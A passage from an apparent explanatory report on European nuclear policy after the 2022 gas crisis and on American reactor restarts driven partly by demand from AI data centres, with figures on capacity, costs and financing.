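Officials had restricted telehealth mainly because they feared overuse and fraud. Federal auditors found high-risk billing by 1,714 of about 742,000 providers in the pandemic's first year, which partly resolved that objection. Telehealth was also optional, so nobody lost a job for refusing it, as some workers did over a vaccine. If the rule lapses, patients who have stopped driving an hour to see a doctor will notice, as will the clinics that bill for the calls. A bird flu vaccine has no such users to defend it. Achal Prabhala, who sits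 on the board of the World Health Organization's mRNA programme, told KFF Health News that it has no market until a pandemic begins.

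## 2022 to 2026: the gas crisis and European nuclear policy

Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it cut most of its pipeline deliveries, and electricity prices rose to many times their normal level. Several European governments kept reactors open, moved to lift bans on new reactors, or promised to build them. By December 2026, all the extra electricity from these decisions had come from old reactors that had been due to close.

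### Why electricity became so expensive

In 2022 Europe's main power exchanges held an auction for each hour of the next day. They accepted the cheapest offers first, mostly from wind, solar and nuclear plants, then more expensive ones until supply met demand. Every plant whose offer was accepted received the price of the last accepted offer. In much of Europe that offer usually came from a gas plant, so expensive gas raised the price of all electricity, including power from reactors.

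A gas plant burns about 2 megawatt-hours of gas to make 1 megawatt-hour of electricity. The benchmark European gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to a peak of €339 on 26 August 2022, so the fuel cost of a megawatt-hour of electricity went from about €40 to about €678. Electricity on the German exchange averaged about €465 per megawatt-hour that month, about 15 times the 2020 average. Contracts for delivery in 2023 briefly approached €1,000 in Germany and passed €1,100 in France. These prices were higher than the fuel cost because buyers also feared that too few power stations would be running that winter, especially in France.

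Outages at French reactors made the shortage worse. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in safety pipes at one plant and began shutting down other reactors to inspect them. The pandemic had also delayed routine maintenance. By the end of August 2022, 32 of the 56 reactors were out of service, and French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022. Gas plants would have needed about 16 billion cubic metres of gas to replace the lost output, roughly a tenth of what the EU bought from Russia in 2021. France normally exports electricity but had to import it in 2022.

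Working reactors could not produce much more. Jonathan Cobb of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, explained in Al Jazeera's *No nuclear power 'renaissance' as Europe wrestles energy crisis* that most reactors already run full-time, unlike gas plants, which can respond to a shortage. Governments' only quick nuclear option was to keep existing reactors from closing.

### Belgium

A Belgian law of 31 January 2003 banned new reactors and limited the seven existing ones to 40 years. Later amendments let some run for another decade, but the last were still due to close in 2025. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. Together they have a capacity of about 2,060 megawatts. The governing coalition included two green parties, one of which held the energy ministry.

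Belgium went ahead with the rest of its phase-out. Doel 3 closed in September 2022, weeks after the gas price peaked, and Tihange 2 closed in January 2023. Inspectors had found flaws in the steel vessels of both reactors. In 2017 the nearby German city of Aachen handed out iodine tablets because of cracks and leaks at Tihange, according to ThePrint's *Belgium to retain its nuclear plants* (2026). Three older reactors closed in 2025. In total, Belgium shut almost 3,900 megawatts of nuclear capacity after the invasion, nearly twice what it kept.

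Engie, the French company that owned the reactors, had planned for their closure and wanted a good deal before it agreed to keep them running. The negotiations lasted until December 2023. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), the state took a 50% stake in the two reactors, and Engie paid €15 billion to hand over its liability for nuclear waste. Engie's subsidiary then shut each reactor for about three months in 2025 for inspection and upgrades. Both were running again by October.

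Belgium repealed its 2003 nuclear phaseout law only after a change of government. A conservative-led coalition without the greens took office in February 2025, and parliament approved the repeal on 15 May by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The green parties had opposed repeal while they were in power, as Inayatullah (2025) notes in *Belgian parliament scraps nuclear phaseout plan*. The new government wants the two remaining reactors to run until 2045.

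In early 2026 war in the Gulf blocked shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and European energy prices jumped again. On 30 April Belgium signed a letter of intent to buy all seven reactors from Engie and stopped dismantling the five that had closed. *Belgium seeks nationalization of nuclear power plants* (Turki, 2026) links the plan to the war, but the government had wanted to keep reactors running longer for more than a year, so the crisis may only have sped up the plan.

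The two sides still disagree about the price. They have moved their deadline from 1 October to 4 November and then to 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory purchase, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). Engie would rather invest in wind, solar, batteries and gas.

### Germany

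Germany first legislated to end nuclear power in 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but after Fukushima it closed some at once and gave the rest until the end of 2022. Nuclear power had supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, but by 2022 the three remaining reactors, with a capacity of 4,055 megawatts, supplied about 6%. Three others had closed on 31 December 2021, eight weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

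The governing parties argued over the last three reactors for most of 2022. Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, proposed keeping two as an emergency reserve, while the liberal FDP wanted all three to run for longer. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided that all three would run until 15 April 2023. They produced about 6.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in the extra three and a half months, which saved at most 13 terawatt-hours of gas, less than 2% of what Germany burns in a year.

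There were practical reasons to close the plants in April. The owners had not ordered new fuel, which would have taken at least a year to arrive, and the authorities had let them skip a ten-yearly safety review because the plants were about to close. Most German gas heats buildings or supplies factories, and reactors could not quickly replace it in those uses. The Greens, whose party grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, were also unlikely to accept a longer extension.

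The price of gas had also fallen to a little over €40 by mid-April. It had lost more than 90% of its increase since early 2021 within eight months of the peak, whereas the oil price took about five years to lose a similar share of its increase in the 1980s. Fuel ordered in August 2022 would have produced electricity only after the worst of the crisis had passed.

Calls to reopen Germany's closed nuclear plants grew in 2026. In January, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a "serious strategic mistake". In March, the far-right AfD proposed restarts in parliament, according to Taiwan's news agency CNA (2026). In June, a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that the most recently closed reactors could technically be restarted. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes the study behind their letter, which the Radiant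 Energy Group prepared with the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia. The study concludes that up to 14 reactors could run again if dismantling stops in January 2027.

The managers conceded that the plants' owners have no interest in this under the current rules. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, argued that a return would take about four years and cost more than it was worth. The study may be right that the work is feasible, but its sponsors want the reactors back, and every month of dismantling raises the cost. No reactor has restarted, and the law that closed them is still in force.

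### Spain

The 2022 crisis did not change Spain's nuclear phase-out. The government and the plants' owners had agreed in 2019 to close all seven reactors, which produce about a fifth of the country's electricity, between 2027 and 2035. Spain bought little Russian pipeline gas, and it joined Portugal in capping the price of gas used in power stations from June 2022. Spanish ministers also had no urgent decision to make, because the first closure was more than five years away.

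On 14 August 2026, the same Spanish government that had adopted the nuclear phase-out plan allowed the two reactors at Almaraz, with a combined capacity of 2,017 megawatts, to run until June 2030 instead of closing in October 2027 and October 2028. The ministry cited uncertainty in energy markets because of the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine (World Nuclear News, *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant*, 2026). It called the extension limited and temporary and kept 2035 as the end of Spanish nuclear power. If both reactors run at 90% of capacity, the extension would add roughly 35 terawatt-hours, starting in late 2027.

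Extending the life of the Almaraz plant divided the Spanish left, but the conservative PP and the far-right Vox supported it, according to El Plural's *Almaraz reabre la batalla nuclear* (2026). On 29 November the two parties won 184 of the 350 seats in parliament. Both want to repeal the closure timetable, and the PP has promised to process extensions for all five plants within 100 days, as ECOticias' *PP y Vox suman 184 escaños en el escrutinio provisional* (2026) reports. They have yet to form a government. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) calls the result a "definitive no" to following Germany, but says housing costs and inflation were bigger issues in the election than energy.

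### Shocks, elections and closing dates

Incumbent governments in all three countries responded to a shortage by granting limited exemptions that left the phase-out in force. Belgium exempted two reactors, Germany let three run a few months longer, and Spain let two run a few years longer. The parties in power had all supported closure, so elections cannot explain these decisions, and the shocks probably do. Repeal, however, came with a new government in Belgium, and if it happens in Spain, it will also come with a new government. Germany has a new chancellor, but so far only the government's statements about the phase-out have changed.

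The length of each exemption seems to have depended on how soon the reactors were due to close. At the time of the invasion, Germany's last three reactors had ten months left, Belgium's newest two had more than three years, and Spain's first had over five. Ten months was too short to order fuel and carry out a safety review. Belgium had time for both, even with a long argument with Engie, and Spain could put off its decision until the next crisis. Three countries are too few to prove this, and they differed in other ways. Belgium got about half its electricity from reactors in 2021, so closing them all would have been much harder there than in Germany.

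### Bans under review

Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, but the country's four existing ones, with a capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, may run as long as the regulator considers them safe. Campaigners began collecting signatures against the ban in August 2022, when the Swiss feared winter power cuts. Their "Blackout initiative" led parliament to pass a counter-proposal on 18 June 2026 that would let the authorities license new plants again, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote will take place in February 2027.

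Italians rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011. Dell'Anna and Zaba's *Which EU countries could reverse their nuclear energy phaseouts?* reports that the government has now introduced a bill to allow it. Italy makes almost half its electricity from gas, most of it imported, so it has more reason than most countries to want an alternative. But a right-wing coalition that favors nuclear power also took office in October 2022, at the height of the gas crisis, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift is due to the crisis and how much to the change of government.

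Denmark's parliament decided in 1985 not to build reactors. In May 2025 two-thirds of its members backed an inquiry into whether to reconsider. The energy minister, Lars Aagaard, wanted to know what could support a grid built on wind and solar power, a concern that predates the one about Russian gas.

### New reactors

The two best-known European reactor-building programmes predate Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot have contributed to the decisions to start them. The Dutch coalition agreed in December 2021 to build two reactors, and President Emmanuel Macron announced six for France in February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. The gas shortage may have contributed, since gas prices had been rising since the summer of 2021 and the Dutch mentioned dependence on imports.

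Macron had earlier planned to cut nuclear power from about 70% of French electricity to 50%. He now planned six new reactors with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, and an option for eight more. He expected construction to start by 2028 and cost about $57 billion. In December 2025, EDF estimated the cost at €72.8 billion in 2020 prices and expected the first reactor to open in 2038. The Netherlands has accepted that its planned reactors will miss their original date of 2035. It also hopes to keep its only working reactor, at Borssele, open beyond 2033.

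Sweden has done more than either to solve the financing problem. Three parties that had long wanted more reactors came to power after the September 2022 election. They removed the legal limit of ten reactors at three sites, and in May 2025 parliament approved state loans for up to about 5,000 megawatts of new reactors. The state will also guarantee the electricity price through a contract for difference, under which it pays the owner when the market price is below an agreed level and the owner pays the state when it is above.

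In June 2026, the first applicant, Videberg Kraft, chose three Rolls-Royce reactors with a total capacity of about 1,500 megawatts. The Swedish government then decided to take a 60% stake in the company. The government may also put in up to 34.3 billion kronor during construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). The European Commission should rule on the aid in late 2027, and the first reactor could start in the mid-2030s.

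Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026), on Sweden's decision to support a new nuclear project, mentions a cost of around €40 billion. For 1,500 megawatts, that would be about €27,000 per kilowatt, far more than even the Vogtle reactors in Georgia cost. The figure probably refers to a programme roughly three times as large, for which a Swedish inquiry gave a similar total in 2024.

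A plan this slow has to survive several elections, and Sweden's nearly failed at the first. The Social Democrats won the most votes in September 2026, and the Centre party had promised to support them. But on 29 November the Centre party instead joined a centre-right coalition that will continue the nuclear expansion, as Cunnane (2026) reports in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*. An official inquiry has also proposed compensating companies if a later government closes their reactors, according to the government press release *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). This would make the revival expensive to undo.

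| Decision | Country | Capacity (megawatts) | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life extension | Belgium, to 2035 | 2,060 | About 16 terawatt-hours a year |
| Life extension | Germany, to April 2023 | 4,055 | About 6.7 terawatt-hours in all |
| Life extension | Spain, to June 2030 | 2,017 | Nothing extra before late 2027 |
| Ban repealed | Belgium | None planned in detail | No reactor ordered |
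| Ban under review | Switzerland, Italy, Denmark | None | A referendum, a bill and an inquiry |
| New reactors | France | About 10,000 | Site preparation |
| New reactors | Sweden | About 1,500 | Supplier chosen, aid awaiting approval |
| New reactors | Netherlands | Two large reactors | Planning |

Britain fits the same pattern. In April 2022 Prime Minister Boris Johnson promised eight reactors, but by 2026 investors had committed to only two, at Sizewell. EDF has repeatedly postponed closing two older plants, Hartlepool and Heysham 1, which were due to stop in 2024 and are still running.

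### Was it a renaissance?

Several experts told Al Jazeera in autumn 2022 that Europe was not seeing a nuclear renaissance. Nicolas Berghmans of the French institute IDDRI saw a "change of tide" at most, and said a renaissance would require Europe to invest in more plants. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment thought the war had strengthened countries' existing preferences and slowed some phase-outs. The experts pointed to the cost of new reactors, the years needed to build them and the shortage of skilled people.

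Policy changes made in response to the crisis did little to raise nuclear output. Belgium and Germany closed about 7,900 megawatts of nuclear capacity after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, almost four times what Belgium kept open by extending reactor lives. None of the nine countries considered in detail here has begun building a reactor it planned in response to the crisis. Nuclear output in the EU did rise by 4.8% between 2023 and 2024, but Dell'Anna and Zaba attribute this mainly to France. EDF's pipe repairs had brought French output back to about 362 terawatt-hours in 2024, 83 more than in 2022. That increase was five times the electricity the Belgian extension added per year.

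Construction also faces much the same obstacles that the sceptics described. *Brussels is edging towards pragmatism over nuclear energy* (2026), from the Brussels research institute CEPS, notes that owners approved Europe's recent late and over-budget reactors in the easier economic conditions of the 2000s, and warns that similar delays would now be financially "lethal". It calls financing the main bottleneck and suggests that perhaps only Sweden has put the necessary support in place.

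The sceptics did underestimate how far policy would move. Even Cobb, who was friendlier to nuclear power, said in 2022 that new reactors in Belgium were a long way off, though the country's extension might be a first step towards them. Belgium repealed its ban on new reactors less than three years later. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called Europe's retreat from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". The Commission has also proposed making nuclear projects eligible for the EU's 2028–2034 budget, though Dell'Anna and Zaba think the proposal is unlikely to pass.

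Nuclear power also leaves Europe partly dependent on Russia. In 2020, EU utilities bought about 20% of their natural uranium and 26% of their enrichment services from Russia, and several eastern member states run Russian-built reactors that need Russian parts.

### Opinion, waste and safety

In a 2024 EU survey that Turki cites, about 56% of people expected nuclear energy to have a positive effect on their lives over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative one. Opposition had been falling for years before the gas crisis. In April 2023, 59% of Germans told the broadcaster ARD that closing the country's last reactors was wrong. Two years later, a poll reported by Inayatullah found 55% in favour of reversing nuclear policy. The two German polls asked different questions, but there is no sign that support for nuclear power grew further in Germany once gas became cheaper.

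Much of this support may be the same "reluctant acceptance" that researchers found in Britain. The pro-nuclear campaigner Zion Lights told Dell'Anna and Zaba that Europe was going through "a slow recognition of trade-offs" rather than a sudden conversion. Explaining the Danish inquiry in World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*, Aagaard asked whether anyone could say with confidence that the technology was safe and where the waste would go, the same questions opponents had asked in 1985.

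Europe has made some progress on nuclear waste, but little of it came from the crisis. Finland has built a deep underground store, and Sweden began building one in 2025, both after decades of preparation. Belgium's agreement with Engie settled who would pay for the waste but left open where to bury it. The war raised a new safety objection when Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Greenpeace cites the fighting there as an example of the danger of relying on reactors.

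The Swiss referendum in February will test opinion more directly than a survey can, and it will cover only reactors. In 2017, 58% of voters backed the law that contained the ban, but the law also promised more support for renewable energy, so some of them may have cared little about reactors.

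## 2023 to 2026: data-centre demand and American reactor restarts

In 2024 technology companies began signing contracts of twenty years or more for nuclear electricity to match what their AI data centres use. The owners of three closed American reactors are now trying to restart them, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. None was generating electricity by 5 December 2026, although one had its fuel loaded and was in final testing.

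### How fast demand is growing

Americans used about as much electricity in 2020 as in 2007, because more efficient lamps, appliances and factories offset economic growth. Use then rose by about 1.7% a year to a record in 2025. That growth was slow by historical standards, but many utilities had stopped planning for any.

Data centres are one cause of rising American electricity demand, along with new factories, electric cars and electric heating. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, estimated that American data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4% of the country's electricity use. Worldwide, data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 1,000 in 2030, with AI facilities accounting for three quarters of the increase.

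That would be growth of nearly 16% a year. If the three closed reactors ran at 90% of capacity, they would produce about 18 terawatt-hours a year, or 3.5% of the worldwide increase. Regional forecasts are less reliable than the global one because developers often ask several utilities to supply the same data centre, and each utility may count it.

### Why a technology company pays extra

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Suppose that one drawing a gigawatt costs $40 billion to build and equip, and that its owner writes this off over five years, at $8 billion a year. Paying $50 per megawatt-hour above the market price would add about $440 million a year, between 5% and 6% of the write-off. (These are round figures for illustration.)

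The companies can afford the premium, and their climate pledges give them a reason to pay it. Google has promised to run on carbon-free power at every hour by 2030, and Microsoft has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by the same year. Solar farms alone cannot meet an hourly promise, because data centres run all night. By adding supply, a contract to reopen a closed plant also helps the companies answer the complaint that data centres take electricity from everyone else.

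In a power purchase agreement, a company promises to buy a plant's output on agreed terms for many years. The plant still feeds the public grid, and the buyer counts the output against its own use. The owner can use the contract to borrow from a bank, which lends against income from a creditworthy customer instead of a guess about future electricity prices. Normally the buyer pays only for electricity the plant delivers, so the owner bears the risk that the repairs fail.

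The planned restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which should cost $1.6 billion, shows how much the price of power matters. Neither side has published the price Microsoft will pay, but analysts at the bank Jefferies put it at $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour in 2024. At $110, with running costs of $45 and output at 90% of capacity, the plant would earn back the restart cost in less than four years, before interest and tax. At a market price of $60, that would take 16 years, and the plant's old licence has only about seven left.

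### The three restarts

| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Michigan | Pennsylvania | Iowa |
| Capacity (megawatts) | 805 | 835 | 615 |
| Closed | May 2022 | September 2019 | August 2020 |
| Main buyer | Two electricity cooperatives | Microsoft, for 20 years | Google, for 25 years |
| Federal loan | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Old licence expires | 2031 | 2034 | 2034 |
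| State of work, December 2026 | Fuelled, in testing | Repairs, licence requests pending | Inspections, licence requests pending |
| Planned return | By March 2027 | 2027 | Early 2029 |

McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, that all three plants closed before their licences expired, mainly because their electricity was too expensive. Neither an accident nor a ban had closed them. A higher price for electricity was therefore enough to make restarting them worth considering, and their owners did not first have to win an argument about safety.

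American rules made no provision for restarting a closed reactor. Once an owner certifies that a reactor has closed for good and removes the fuel, the licence no longer allows the owner to load fuel or run the reactor. Owners seeking a restart have had to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption from that rule and for amendments that restore the old operating conditions.

#### Palisades

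Entergy closed the Palisades nuclear plant on Lake Michigan as it left the wholesale electricity market. Holtec, a decommissioning company, took over the plant to dismantle it. Holtec had removed the fuel but done nothing irreversible when Michigan officials, who wanted to keep the jobs and the power, encouraged it to restart the plant instead. It asked for federal help as early as July 2022 and was refused that year. It later secured $300 million from the state and, in 2024, a federal loan.

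Data-centre demand played the smallest part in the restart that has come furthest. Holtec first wanted to reopen the plant before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so demand from AI cannot explain its initial interest. The plant's customers are cooperatives that supply homes, farms and businesses in rural Michigan and neighbouring states, and the federal government gave them more than $1.3 billion to help them buy clean power.

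The NRC approved the main licence changes in July 2025. By then the repairs had become harder, because inspectors had found signs of cracking in more than 1,000 steam generator tubes in 2024. Each steam generator has thousands of these thin tubes, which carry hot radioactive water from the reactor to boil clean water outside them. Holtec fitted sleeves inside damaged tubes instead of replacing the steam generators. It also replaced the fittings where tubes and rods pass through the reactor's lid, cleaned the pipes chemically, overhauled the turbine and installed a new fuel-handling machine. More than 5,000 tasks remained in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026).

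Holtec had first hoped to restart Palisades in late 2025. Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September, after one fuel assembly tilted when the loading machine released it. Engineers designed and built a tool in two weeks to retrieve it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that all 204 assemblies were in place by 30 November and the reactor lid was on. Holtec still had to finish its tests, heat and pressurise the cooling system, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

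Energy Secretary Chris Wright toured the Palisades plant in October. He hoped it would restart by the end of November but predicted a restart by the end of the year, according to Arney (2026), in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman who had voted against the law that funded the restart, also attended. In September, Holtec's target was early 2027, according to Symonds (2026), in *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor*. The company's sales contracts require the plant to be in service by March.

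#### Crane

Three Mile Island's unit 1 is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The 1979 accident destroyed unit 2, but unit 1 ran until 2019. Its owner closed it because it was losing money and Pennsylvania's legislators would not give it the kind of subsidy that New York and Illinois had given their reactors.

Constellation, which now owns the plant, announced the restart in September 2024 together with the Microsoft contract. The work includes the turbine, the generator, the cooling and control systems and a new main transformer. The steam generators date only from 2009, so Constellation avoids the worst of the problems at Palisades.

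Getting onto the grid can take longer than the repairs, because the grid operator may have to strengthen its lines first. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. In September the NRC found that the restart would have no significant effect on the environment. Constellation has also applied for the exemption and three licence amendments. The company says it is ahead of schedule and wants to run Crane until 2054, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

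#### Duane Arnold

Iowa's only nuclear plant was due to close in October 2020. Its main customer had agreed to end its contract early because replacing the plant with wind and other cheaper sources was expected to save Iowans $300 million. A windstorm damaged the plant that August, and its owner, NextEra, did not restart it.

NextEra announced in October 2025 that it would restart Duane Arnold, with Google buying most of the output. In June 2026 the Iowa Utilities Commission certified the project, and in September the Department of Energy closed its loan, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). The NRC still has to approve the restart, and NextEra must replace the cooling towers that the storm wrecked.

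### V.C. Summer, eight years on

The two unfinished reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina would add more capacity, about 2,200 megawatts, but are much riskier. The American Nuclear Society's *SC Nuclear Summit focuses on V.C. Summer* (2025) reports that after the owners abandoned the reactors in 2017, courts convicted former executives of fraud, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper passed its share of the debt on to its customers.

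In December 2025 Santee Cooper agreed terms with Brookfield, the investment firm that owns a majority of Westinghouse, the reactors' designer. Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion and aim to leave the utility a quarter of the finished plant. But Santee Cooper gets the money only if both sides make a final investment decision, and the cost of completing the reactors could change the utility's share. World Nuclear News' *MoU marks next step in potential VC Summer sale* puts that decision 18 to 24 months away, in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Brookfield has since picked a start-up, The Nuclear Company, to manage the work.

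The same utilities did not wait for it. In June 2026 South Carolina's regulators let Santee Cooper and Dominion Energy, which had taken over the other owner of V.C. Summer, build a gas plant for about $5 billion. The regulators refused an environmental group's request to cap the cost (Howland, 2026, *Dominion Energy, Santee Cooper receive state approval for $5B gas project*). The plant's capacity is 2,180 MW, almost exactly that of the two reactors (Industrial Info Resources, *South Carolina Regulators Give Green Light to 2,180-MW Gas-Fired Power Plant*). It will cost about $2,300 per kilowatt to build, against more than $15,000 at Vogtle, though the utilities will also have to buy gas for decades.

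### Small reactors

Technology companies have also signed agreements for small modular reactors, which makers hope to build largely in factories. In October 2024 Google agreed to support 500 megawatts from Kairos Power by 2035, and Amazon backed X-energy's plan for more than 5,000 megawatts by 2039. In January 2026 Meta announced plans for 1,200 megawatts with Oklo and for up to eight TerraPower reactors totalling about 2,800 megawatts.

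Most of these agreements are closer to options than to orders. The buyer provides some money early, and the rest depends on licences, sites and prices that nobody yet knows. The firmest commitment is for a 50-megawatt Kairos plant in Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, has agreed to buy the plant's output on Google's behalf.

Such agreements can collapse when the expected price of power rises. In an earlier project, a group of Utah towns and their neighbours planned to buy power from six small NuScale reactors in Idaho. When the expected price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies, too few towns signed up, and the partners cancelled the project in November 2023. A technology company can tolerate a higher price than a small town, but it can also withdraw before a plant is built.

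### Federal targets and licensing

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They call for American capacity to rise from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030. They also require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk.

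Meeting the 2050 target would take about 12 gigawatts of new capacity a year, more than five times the combined capacity of the two new Vogtle reactors. World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project* mentions a partnership between the government, Brookfield and the uranium company Cameco to build at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors, which may provide the initial funding. At Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, $80 billion would buy about five reactors. To build ten with that money, Westinghouse would have to cut the cost per kilowatt to less than half of Vogtle's.

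Faster licensing will help less than the orders imply. Vogtle and V.C. Summer both received their licences in 2012, and their worst delays came afterwards. According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026), the NRC renewed its certification of their design, the AP1000, in October 2026. Licensing is therefore not the main obstacle to building another. Developers of small reactors have more to gain from faster licensing because their designs are new to the regulator. Critics fear for the NRC's independence, particularly since Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

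### Megawatts promised and megawatts delivered

Raising the output of a running reactor is easier than any of this. Engineers fit better turbines or pumps, or measure the reactor's heat more precisely so that it can run closer to its limit. *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026) reports that Google signed a 20-year contract in October 2026 for 890 megawatts of such upgrades at 11 Constellation reactors. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. That is two and a half times the cost per kilowatt of the Crane restart and less than a third of Vogtle's.

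At the other extreme, The Nuclear Company proposed a 6,600-megawatt site in Kentucky the same month, with room for up to six AP1000 reactors (Patel, 2026, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*).

| Plan (megawatts) | Announced | Output sold under firm contract | Work under way on site | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three restarts | 2,255 | 2,255 | 2,255 | 0 |
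| Google's upgrades | 890 | 890 | Planning | 0 |
| V.C. Summer | 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kentucky site | 6,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small reactors for Google, Amazon and Meta | About 9,500 | 50 | Up to 50 | 0 |

The list is incomplete and omits, for example, TerraPower's 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming, which received a construction permit in March 2026. Of the some 21,000 megawatts listed, owners have sold about 15% and are working on about 11%, nearly all of it in plants that date from the 1970s.

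Other sources are meeting the new demand in the meantime. At the start of 2026, the U.S. Energy Information Administration listed the capacity developers planned to add that year. The output figures below are based on solar farms running at 24% of capacity, wind farms at 34%, gas plants at 60% and reactors at 90%.

| Source | Capacity planned for 2026 (gigawatts) | Output in a full year (terawatt-hours) |
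|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43 | 91 |
| Batteries | 24 | None of their own |
| Wind | 12 | 35 |
| Gas | 6 | 33 |
| Three restarts, once all are running | 2.3 | 18 |

One year's planned solar farms would generate about five times as much electricity as the three restarted reactors, and several years sooner. Solar farms generate only in daylight, and batteries typically store only about four hours of output, so gas plants supply much of the power at other times. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that gas supplied more than 40% of the electricity used by American data centres and nuclear power about 20%.

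### If the AI boom ends

A slump in AI would hit these plans unevenly. Palisades would be barely affected, since its customers are cooperatives. Microsoft and Google would probably have to keep paying for power from Crane and Duane Arnold. The contracts are not public, but such agreements usually bind the buyer whether or not it needs the electricity. Both companies could probably afford this, since they earned large profits before the AI boom.

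Delay is the greater risk to the restarts, because a buyer that no longer wants the power may be free to end its contract if the plant misses its deadline. Crane has some spare time in its schedule, but Palisades has almost none.

Once a plant has restarted, it is worth running whenever the price of power exceeds its running costs, as EDF's finished reactors were in the 1980s. If Crane lost its customer and had to sell at a market price of $60 per megawatt-hour, it would still earn $15 more than its running costs on each one, on the assumptions used earlier. Its owner would keep it running, though the restart would have been a poor investment.

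V.C. Summer, the Kentucky site and most of the small reactors have no such protection. Their backers would commit money around 2027 or 2028 to plants that open in the 2030s, based on a forecast of what data centres will need by then. Exxon took the same kind of risk when it invested in shale oil in 1980.

A fall in AI shares alarmed these investors in late 2026. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, and American chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors doubted the returns on AI spending and worried about how companies were borrowing for it. Work at Palisades continued while shares fell, but that is weak evidence about the plants that depend on technology companies. The drop in share prices is more likely to hurt reactor start-ups, which have little income and raise money by selling shares.

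The AI slowdown may not reduce the need for electricity soon. During the sell-off, the International Energy Agency published its projection that data centres' electricity use would double, and it said that grid connections and scarce equipment, rather than a lack of customers, were limiting growth. Planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia would need far more power than the local grids can supply, so developers could cancel many of them before demand fell below that supply.

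### Who would lose, and who pays now

If Constellation could not repay its loan for Crane, its shareholders would lose money first and the Department of Energy second. Taxpayers have more at stake at Palisades, where public money has paid for most of the restart. The Department lost money in the 1980s when the loan for the Great Plains coal gasification plant went unpaid.

Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation told McDermott that he could think of no worse use of taxpayers' money. He argued that demand for the power is so high that the projects carry little risk and need no federal help. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council thought the loans were a terrific way to get electricity that the country needs. The timing supports Spencer's argument at two of the three plants. Constellation and NextEra already had buyers when they announced their restarts, about a year before they got their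 loans. Holtec had no such buyer for Palisades and probably could not have gone ahead without the government.

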